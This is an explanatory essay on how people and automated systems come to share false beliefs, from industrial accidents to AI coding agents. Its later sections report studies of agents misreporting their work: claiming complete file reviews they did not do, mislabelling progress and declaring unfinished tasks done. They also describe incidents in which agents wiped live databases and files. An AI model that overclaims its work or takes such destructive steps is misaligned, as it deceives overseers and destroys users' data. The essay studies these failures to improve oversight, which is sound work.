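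People had been smelling the oil since the previous evening, but they had called the emergency services, not Enbridge. After the first call, at 9:25 p.m., firefighters searched the area and found nothing, but their gas detector probably could not have picked up the oil unless they were very close to it. The dispatcher repeatedly told later callers that firefighters had already been sent to investigate, instead of sending them again.

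At 11:17 a.m., a worker from a gas utility called Enbridge's control room to say that oil was getting into a creek. A minute later, the controllers closed the valves on either side of the rupture.

### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Common cause | Neglected source | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A light that showed the command to the valve, not the valve's position | Temperature of the valve's outlet pipe; water in the sump | 2 hours 22 minutes, until the crew closed the backup valve |
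| Royal Majesty | Loss of the satellite signal, which affected the autopilot, its alarm, the map and the hourly plots | The Loran-C receiver; the depth sounder; the lookouts | About 33 hours, until the ship was about to run aground |
| Marshall | A diagnosis of column separation, which people used to explain each new alarm | Oil pumped in compared with oil received; a walk along the line | 17 hours 19 minutes, until an outsider telephoned |

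At Marshall, the common cause was an explanation rather than an instrument. The leak-detection software gave alarms consistent with a rupture, and replacing the sensors would have done little good while the analysts could still explain away the readings. On the Royal Majesty, the cause was an instrument, so even a diligent officer who compared the chart, the map and the autopilot every few minutes would have found them in perfect agreement. An engineer who checks an agent's report against a dashboard that the agent fills in has the same problem.

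Crews therefore need a source of information that doesn't share the fault, but having one may not be enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had the pipe temperature, and the controllers at Marshall had the missing oil, but each group interpreted the evidence to fit what it already believed. Psychologists call this fixation. A newcomer may have helped at Three Mile Island, but at Marshall a manager agreed to a third restart even after a newcomer found the decisive pressure drop.

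### Hindsight and missing cases

Readers of these accounts already know that the valve was open, the ship was off course and the pipe had burst, so every alarm looks unambiguous to them. The NTSB's timeline of the 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill shows that Enbridge's controllers discussed the alarms repeatedly, consulted the person whose job was to interpret them, and got the wrong answer. The operator on duty when the pipe ruptured was also responsible for three other pipelines. Yet Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reports that three shifts "ignored" numerous alarms, and quotes the NTSB's chairman, Debbie Hersman, comparing the staff to the bungling policemen of silent films.

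Louder alarms might help prevent accidents when people ignore alarms, but they probably won't help much when people notice the alarms and explain them wrongly. In that case, having someone walk along the pipeline might help.

Investigators can correct for hindsight by asking what a signal would have meant to the person who received it. The NTSB did this for a radio call from a fishing boat to a cruise ship in the area, made almost two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded. The call did not sound urgent and gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, so the NTSB thought it reasonable that he didn't respond. It was less forgiving about the missing buoy and the red lights, because these conflicted with what he should have seen if the ship had been on course.

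What people believed is also hard to establish afterwards. At Three Mile Island, the shift supervisor remembered pipe temperatures of around 230°F, while the plant's records showed 285°F. The chief officer's account of checking the Loran-C receiver may also be unreliable, and he had an obvious reason to say he had made the check. The evidence from Marshall is better on this point because the NTSB could quote the controllers' phone calls from that night, made before they knew about the rupture.

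Investigators also rarely study errors that do no harm. Before 1995, the Royal Majesty's officers usually noticed its brief GPS failures and steered by another method for a few minutes. These episodes are in the public record only because a later failure put the ship aground. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and no serious harm followed. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos about the danger, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

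Accident reports therefore can't show how often shared false beliefs occur, what fraction of them people catch, or whether a habit that failed was usually sensible. If column separation had caused nearly every similar alarm in the past, the first analyst's diagnosis at 6:05 p.m. was a reasonable guess, and the serious mistake was keeping it after an hour of pumping had failed to fill the pipe. Judging this would require a count of all such alarms and their causes, including alarms when nothing leaked.

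The missing cases probably also make shared errors look longer-lasting than they usually are. A wrong belief about a ship's position that lasts ten minutes in the open ocean seldom leads to a grounding. The 33 hours on the Royal Majesty show how long such an error can last when every routine check draws on the same source, but they are a poor guide to the typical duration.

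## Why do overseers stop checking automation that usually works?

The Royal Majesty's officers trusted an alarm that had usually worked. Human-factors researchers distinguish two errors that such trust can cause. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants, and so missing failures. Automation bias means following the system's output instead of looking for and weighing other information.

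Suppose an agent backs up a database every night, and a dashboard shows the size of each archive. After two months of good backups, the engineer shows complacency by no longer looking at the dashboard, and misses the night when the size drops to zero. The next morning, the agent recommends deleting the old copy. The engineer shows automation bias by approving the deletion because the agent recommended it, although the archive's size is one click away.

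Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as approving the deletion, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Missing the zero could count as both an error of omission and complacency, so automation bias and complacency overlap.

### The flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In one experiment, participants did two tasks by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks, while a computer watched the aircraft's gauges for faults.

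*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for a group of 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, 16 faults made the pointer on one of four gauges drift from the centre. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

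For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the other group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 later ones. People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. With the automation switched off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

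Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes neglected the gauges about as much as people whose automation missed two. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter reinforces this view.

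Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The neglect therefore depended on having other work to do. This is discouraging for overseers of AI agents, since people often give an agent a task so that they can do something else.

### Looking without taking anything in

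In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. People with several things to do shift their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Because the automation seldom fails, this usually causes them no harm, which encourages them to give the automated task even less attention.

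Overseers who pay less attention may look less often, or they may look without taking in what is there. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss eye-tracking studies in which people looked directly at the relevant display and still missed the failure. Some people who followed a wrong recommendation had also looked at the readings that contradicted it. So even if a log showed that the engineer opened the dashboard, the engineer might not have registered the zero.

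The review concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Telling people to verify the automation's output does not reliably prevent automation bias. Letting trainees experience automation failures looks more promising, though it does not remove the problem.

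### Can it be rational to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the term "complacency" in *Attention and Complacency*, a paper from 2000. Every look at the gauges takes time away from other tasks. If the automation rarely fails, even an ideal monitor should look only occasionally, and will miss some failures that happen between looks. A missed failure alone therefore doesn't prove complacency, and researchers would also have to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

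The trade-off can be put in a simple formula. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

A check is worth making when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that something has gone wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one backup in a thousand fails, losing the data would cost $50,000, and opening the archive would certainly reveal a failure but takes $10 worth of the engineer's time. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 1 × $50,000 = $50, so the engineer should check. If the archive held only old logs worth $500, the expected benefit would be 50 cents, and it would be sensible to skip the check.

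The flight-simulator experiment was open to this objection because the researchers had told participants that the gauges were automated and that they should therefore focus on the other two tasks. Participants who neglected the gauges were, to some extent, following instructions. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later applied a model of the costs of attention to published data from this type of simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain by growing complacency.

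Parasuraman and Manzey agreed that researchers need a standard to compare people with, and pointed to experiments that have one. In these experiments, an automated aid diagnoses faults in a simulated life-support system, and the researchers know which readings are needed to confirm each diagnosis. Participants often accepted a diagnosis after looking at only some of those readings. Their checks were incomplete, but an ideal monitor might also skip some readings if the aid were almost always right.

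The 1992 data are better evidence against the objection. The automation's average reliability over the session was the same for the constant and varying groups, and so were the instructions, yet the varying group caught far more failures. Changing reliability does give people a reason to stay alert, because they can't predict how reliable the automation will be in the next ten minutes. But the people who had seven failures to catch in every block also had a strong reason to look, and they didn't look often enough. The objection is more convincing for automation that fails once in a thousand times.

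### How often users approve actions without reading them

Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are probably safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't show that users aren't reading the requests. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they push back more on an approach than on a single step.

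A better test includes a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in the result. Even so, 13.6% is a very low refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands.

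Some developers who review an agent's code carefully are less careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a command can delete a file without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Perhaps heavier users hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the result suggests that telling people about the risks won't be enough to make them more careful.

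For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied developers through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. The developers adjusted their scrutiny to how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had, which is roughly what the formula recommends. But Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a considered preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond what the agent should have done.

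New users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues add that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. These users may therefore be moving from approving each step to watching for problems, which works only if the problems are visible.

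Overseers who read every request can still miss what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. In another common pattern, found in 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, including code that deletes files the request doesn't mention.

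A user who approves a command without reading it may have no idea what it did until the agent reports that the step succeeded. The user will probably accept the report, including any errors in it, because they have seen nothing to contradict it.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing automated systems gradually weakens the abilities that good oversight requires. The idea goes back to Bainbridge (1983), who observed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare, difficult cases.

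Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with agents because the user has to follow a plan with many steps, often while doing other work. Users grow tired of approving requests and stop reading them closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so they become less able to tell when the agent has done it badly.

Training could then reinforce the problem. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which make careful checking less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it or the agent trying to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this loop is possible but do not measure it.

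They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by noting that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They answer the claim that better explanations and logs will solve the problem by saying that these tools help, but that users rarely study explanations in detail and the explanations can be wrong.

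The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting harm. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, although those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. For longer-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of older automation and other uses of AI, along with users' own accounts. None of this evidence shows how much worse a particular engineer becomes after a year of overseeing agents.

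### Active checks that cannot expose the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without careful evaluation. The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. Some knew they were checking less, while others noticed only afterwards. One of the latter started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

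The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, its code failed automatic checks, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, the code contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

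Participants readily noticed the visible failures, and in any case they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it.

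The chance of finding a defect depended heavily on the task, but confidence hardly did:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
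| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants did at least one check beyond the required ones in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of these checks would have given the same result whether or not the defect was there. In the billing task, for example, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose the missing refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose them, because the total should be zero.

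Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each task. The 43 unfixed defects break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
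| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which make up 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They did check the code, but everything they saw agreed with the agent's claim that it worked. In the formula for deciding whether to check, d was zero or close to zero, so these checks were a waste of time however quick they were. Worse, a passed test feels like evidence, and one participant explained that when the test cases and the required checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

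This also weakens the argument that people check less because it is rational to do so. Someone who deliberately saves effort should end up unsure whether the code is right, but most of the participants who missed the defects were confident. They had checked too little and misjudged what their checks had shown. One participant did say that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't merit more effort, which is reasonable in a laboratory.

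Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How often participants used agents made no detectable difference, but a study of 36 people is too small to rule out that frequent use erodes oversight. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. They probably spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so asking people to take longer might not help them find more defects.

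A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, on 91% of tasks compared with 92% in the first round. But they tested the task's requirements somewhat more often and were much more likely to recognise the defect. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, wrote a test for it, and saw the code fail.

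## How often do AI agents give a wrong account of what they have done?

Overseers who check less depend more on the agent's account, which can be wrong in two ways. An agent misreports when its account contradicts its own record, for example when it reports a finished backup although the tool printed "0 tables written". It makes a sincere error when its account matches the record but the evidence is misleading, for example when the tool prints a success message for a backup that failed.

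An agent that misreports what it has done may have lied, guessed or lost track, and the term "misreport" covers all three. A lie and a sincere error both mislead the overseer, but only the sincere error is clearly a shared false belief.

Because of this distinction, there is no single figure for how often agents are wrong. Studies that compare reports with transcripts count only misreports, while studies that compare reports with the system's records, as *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* did for customer-service agents, count both kinds together.

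### Claiming to have read unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured misreporting with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. Agents had to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief in each of five scenarios: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release payments software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. The collections held between 100 and 519 files, and each was small enough for the models to take in at once. The researchers didn't break any tools or press the agents to lie, and they asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

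They tested twelve models, eight of them in their makers' own coding tools. One model refused the three software scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared, even if a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) had read it. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list of files read.

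| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. More than half of all reviews would therefore have misled a reader about what the agent had read. The program's standard was also lenient, and 17.8% of the runs it counted as reading every file covered less than half of the lines.

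Every model misled in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5 misled, it always claimed outright to have read everything, while Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the material it hadn't read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

#### The effect on missed defects

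False claims about having read files would matter less if the agents had skipped only unimportant ones. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. One defect in the planning scenario was a backup job that reported success even when it failed.

| What the agent did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.4% |
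| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed defects at the highest rate, but their readers had a warning. These figures pool all five scenarios, so differences in difficulty may explain part of both results. For example, admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot. A more direct comparison also links missed defects to incomplete reading. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their transcripts, and 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing.

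Agents sometimes gave a wrong account even after reading the relevant lines. When the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof, it approved the proof in some runs. In its reports on those runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked every step line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. If so, the case is borderline, because the transcript contradicts the report but the agent may well have believed the proof was sound.

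#### Possible causes and remedies

Training may encourage misreporting. If the people or programs that grade an agent's work see only its final report, confidently claiming to have finished can earn a better score than admitting gaps. Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. They point out that OpenAI blamed a similar problem in its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without that training, so it may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

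In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to split the work among subagents or forbade them to. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files read from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. It also reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

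Delegation also makes the two kinds of wrong account harder to tell apart. If a subagent skips half its files and tells the main agent that it read them all, the subagent has misreported, but the main agent may repeat the claim in good faith. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. An engineer who read only the main agent's transcript would find nothing to contradict its report.

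These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. For ordinary use, they cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Because that is a share of those episodes, it doesn't show what proportion of sessions contained a false report.

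### Reporting progress during a task

Overseers also ask how a job is going before it is finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can answer accurately at each stage. They had agents work on a simulated telephone company's support desk and end every message to the customer with a label for the current stage. The four labels indicated that the agent was gathering information, was about to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. A program worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and inspecting the simulated system.

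GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled the stage of the job correctly at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after the job was complete, but only 5.8–11.5% of the time in between. The agents had made the changes themselves, so their transcripts contradicted the wrong labels. The five systems that did worst at the middle stage named an earlier stage in 82–90% of their wrong labels there, and declared the job complete too soon in the rest.

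An agent can also cause harm by understating its progress. If it has moved half of a company's user accounts but says it is about to start, an engineer may cancel the job, believing that nothing has changed.

Newer models did better in the middle of the task but worse at the end. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 chose the right label 74–100% of the time while work was under way and 48–64% once it was complete. (The figures for GPT-6 Astra disregard a formatting mistake that would have made all its labels invalid.) When these models were wrong at the end, they always named an earlier stage.

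Some of these agents may have taken "finished" to mean that the customer's problem was solved, rather than that they had nothing left to do. Accuracy at completion differed between jobs that ended with the agent handing the customer to a human and other jobs. After a handover, the agent has nothing left to do but the customer's problem remains, so an agent that understood "finished" this way would sensibly avoid the label.

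The same ambiguity could produce false claims of completion. In a scripted test, the researchers took away a tool that the agent still needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. The nine models tested then announced completion 64.4% of the time, up from 6.2%, although the task was just as unfinished. The agents may have meant that their own part was over, but an overseer who read "completed" would probably stop following the job.

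### Looking for misreports inside the model

An overseer could catch many misreports by reading transcripts, but these can be very long. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead looked for warning signs in the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers. They recorded these numbers at every step while three small open models worked on tasks, some of which were impossible, for example because a file was missing or a tool was broken.

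They defined a misreport by comparing two yes-or-no judgments. Let E be 1 if the transcript supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as asked, and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. The report is unfaithful if

E < R

By this definition, an agent that fails and admits it is faithful. Of 3,210 runs, 940 were unfaithful.

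The researchers then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses the internal numbers to estimate the risk of an unfaithful report. Given one unfaithful run and one faithful run picked at random, the probe assigned the higher risk to the unfaithful one 91–93% of the time. The best language-model judges, which read the files and transcripts, did so 82–84% of the time. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and today's best models might do considerably better.

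The risk was already higher in unfaithful runs before the agent wrote its report, so the system could intervene early. When the risk passed 50%, the system prompted the agent to review its history and check whether the evidence supported its claims. The table gives the rate of unfaithful reports on test tasks, with and without this step. The honesty prompt was an instruction to report failures and limitations.

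| Model | Neutral prompt | Honesty prompt | Neutral prompt and probe | Honesty prompt and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 57.9% | 37.7% | 19.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% | 33.1% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

Asking for honesty helped a lot, and adding the probe helped more. The starting rates are high partly because many of the tasks were impossible by design. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents usually don't have.

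### When the agent's evidence is wrong

The clearest laboratory example of sincere error comes from an experiment with a different purpose. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which agents repair faults in running software while simulated users keep sending it requests. To check that an agent could not pass just by saying it had fixed the problem, they made one database task impossible by running a process, outside the agent's reach, that re-applied the fault about once a second.

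One agent attempted the normal task 17 times and the impossible one 17 times. On the normal task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly every time. On the impossible task, it reported the fault as unresolved in 6 runs and as resolved in 11. In each of those 11 runs, the agent had tested its repair by writing to the database, and the write had succeeded because it came just before the fault returned.

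The transcripts of the 11 runs show a repair followed by a successful test. An engineer reading one would probably have agreed with the agent that the database was fixed, and both would then have held the same false belief. Repeating the write a few seconds later, without repeating the repair, would probably have exposed the error.

Fu and colleagues present the result as evidence about their scoring method, not about agents. That caution is sensible, since they tested one agent on one artificial fault. Even for that agent and fault, the results of 17 runs are compatible with a true rate of false reports from about 41% to 83%. The experiment shows how a sincere error can happen, but we can't use it to estimate the frequency of such errors in ordinary work.

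The main results suggest that agents often stop too soon on more natural faults as well. Across 3,000 trials with ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, agents failed 1,948 times. In 782 of these failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the job done, but did not survive a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the needed repair in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

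These counts mix the two kinds of wrong account. The agents could look up the system's logs and measurements, so some may have had evidence that the service was still unhealthy when they declared it repaired. Others probably saw only signs that it was healthy. More reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the success rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

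### Why honesty cannot correct a sincere error

An agent forms beliefs about the state of a system from the evidence the system produces, and it bases its reports on those beliefs. Honesty training and probes can bring a report into line with what the agent believes. In a sincere error, the report already matches the agent's belief, but the evidence doesn't accurately reflect the state of the system.

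Under Xu and colleagues' definition, the report in the original backup example counts as faithful even though the archive is empty. The transcript contains a success message and no sign of trouble, so E = 1. The agent reports a finished backup, so R = 1, which matches E. The researchers intended to compare reports with transcripts, and their definition does that. But even a perfect probe of this kind would rate the report as low risk. If the system asked the agent to review its history anyway, the agent would find the same success message, unless the request prompted a new test.

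The limit applies to any method that looks only at the model. Suppose the agent has seen exactly the same things whether the archive is full or empty. Its internal activity then can't depend on which is true, and neither can an alarm that a probe derives from that activity:

P(alarm | full archive, same evidence) = P(alarm | empty archive, same evidence)

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so if the odds of a good backup were 20 to 1 after the success message, they should stay at 20 to 1 whatever the probe shows. Zhao and colleagues' proof about matching records uses the same reasoning.

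A probe that finds no sign of dishonesty gives some assurance that the agent believes what it says, but an overseer could easily mistake this for assurance that what it says about the backup is true. If agents became more honest and overseers responded by checking less, shared errors could last longer.

Honesty can still help indirectly, because an honest agent can give its grounds instead of just saying "fixed". If it reports that "the database accepted one test write straight after the repair", an engineer can see how weak the evidence is. In practice, a failed action also rarely produces exactly the same evidence as a successful one. A backup tool that writes an empty archive might finish suspiciously fast, and a model might register this without mentioning it. A probe for doubt, or training that rewards the agent for voicing it, could reveal such a clue, but someone would still have to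 check the archive.

If training makes misreports rarer but the quality of agents' evidence stays the same, a growing share of the remaining wrong accounts will be sincere errors. Reading the transcript would then catch a smaller proportion of wrong accounts.

### Wrong accounts outside the laboratory

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 152 of the incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. One involved Lovable, a company whose agent builds web applications. The agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

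Like accident reports, the taxonomy can't show how often overseers and agents share false beliefs, because its databases contain only failures that someone noticed and reported. Many of the incidents involve chatbots rather than agents that work alone over many steps, and only 38 of the 152 undetected failures came from systems with high autonomy. The researchers also chose to code only what their sources showed, without inferring what anyone believed. An error can go unnoticed because the user trusted a false report or never thought about the matter.

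First-hand accounts sometimes fill this gap. The best documented comes from Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site offering free technical courses. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the same cloud infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent had advised against sharing the infrastructure between the two sites. Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". His new laptop didn't have the right state file, and the work created duplicate resources that then had to be removed.

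During the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive of Grigorev's and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live course site. It then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything listed in the file. Grigorev let it go ahead because it seemed logical for Terraform to remove what Terraform had created. He recalls in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that when the command finished, "I still believed we were cleaning up only the newly created resources." By then, the agent had deleted the site's database, servers and network.

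The agent apparently made the same mistake. Its task was to remove duplicates, and the command it chose was right for that only if the list contained nothing else. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the deletion to confusion over which system was real and which was safe to delete. When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent told him plainly that it was gone, which one would not expect from an agent hiding something.

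Grigorev discovered the problem when he found the course site down and opened the cloud provider's control panel, both of which were independent of the agent's account. The transcript might have warned him earlier, because the agent itself had swapped the state file, but Grigorev writes that he didn't notice this step. According to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. The agent's evidence was less misleading than the success message in the backup example, because a careful reader could have found the mistake in the transcript without looking at the live site.

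Most other accounts show only what one party believed, not both. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user describes asking the company's Codex agent to delete unneeded files from a project folder. The agent deleted about 700 GB from across the computer's main drive. The user evidently thought the agent was working inside the project folder until error messages appeared about protected files elsewhere on the drive. The agent may have thought so too, but the user doesn't say what the agent was trying to delete.

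In a case from July 2026, the developer probably did not share the agent's mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to his website's live database and let it run commands on its own. One command needed a disposable "shadow" database that it could wipe, and the agent gave it the live one. The developer had set up the connection, so he presumably knew the database was live, and asking him first would probably have exposed the mistake. The command wiped all 22 tables. Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data.

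## Why is contrary evidence seen and not acted on?

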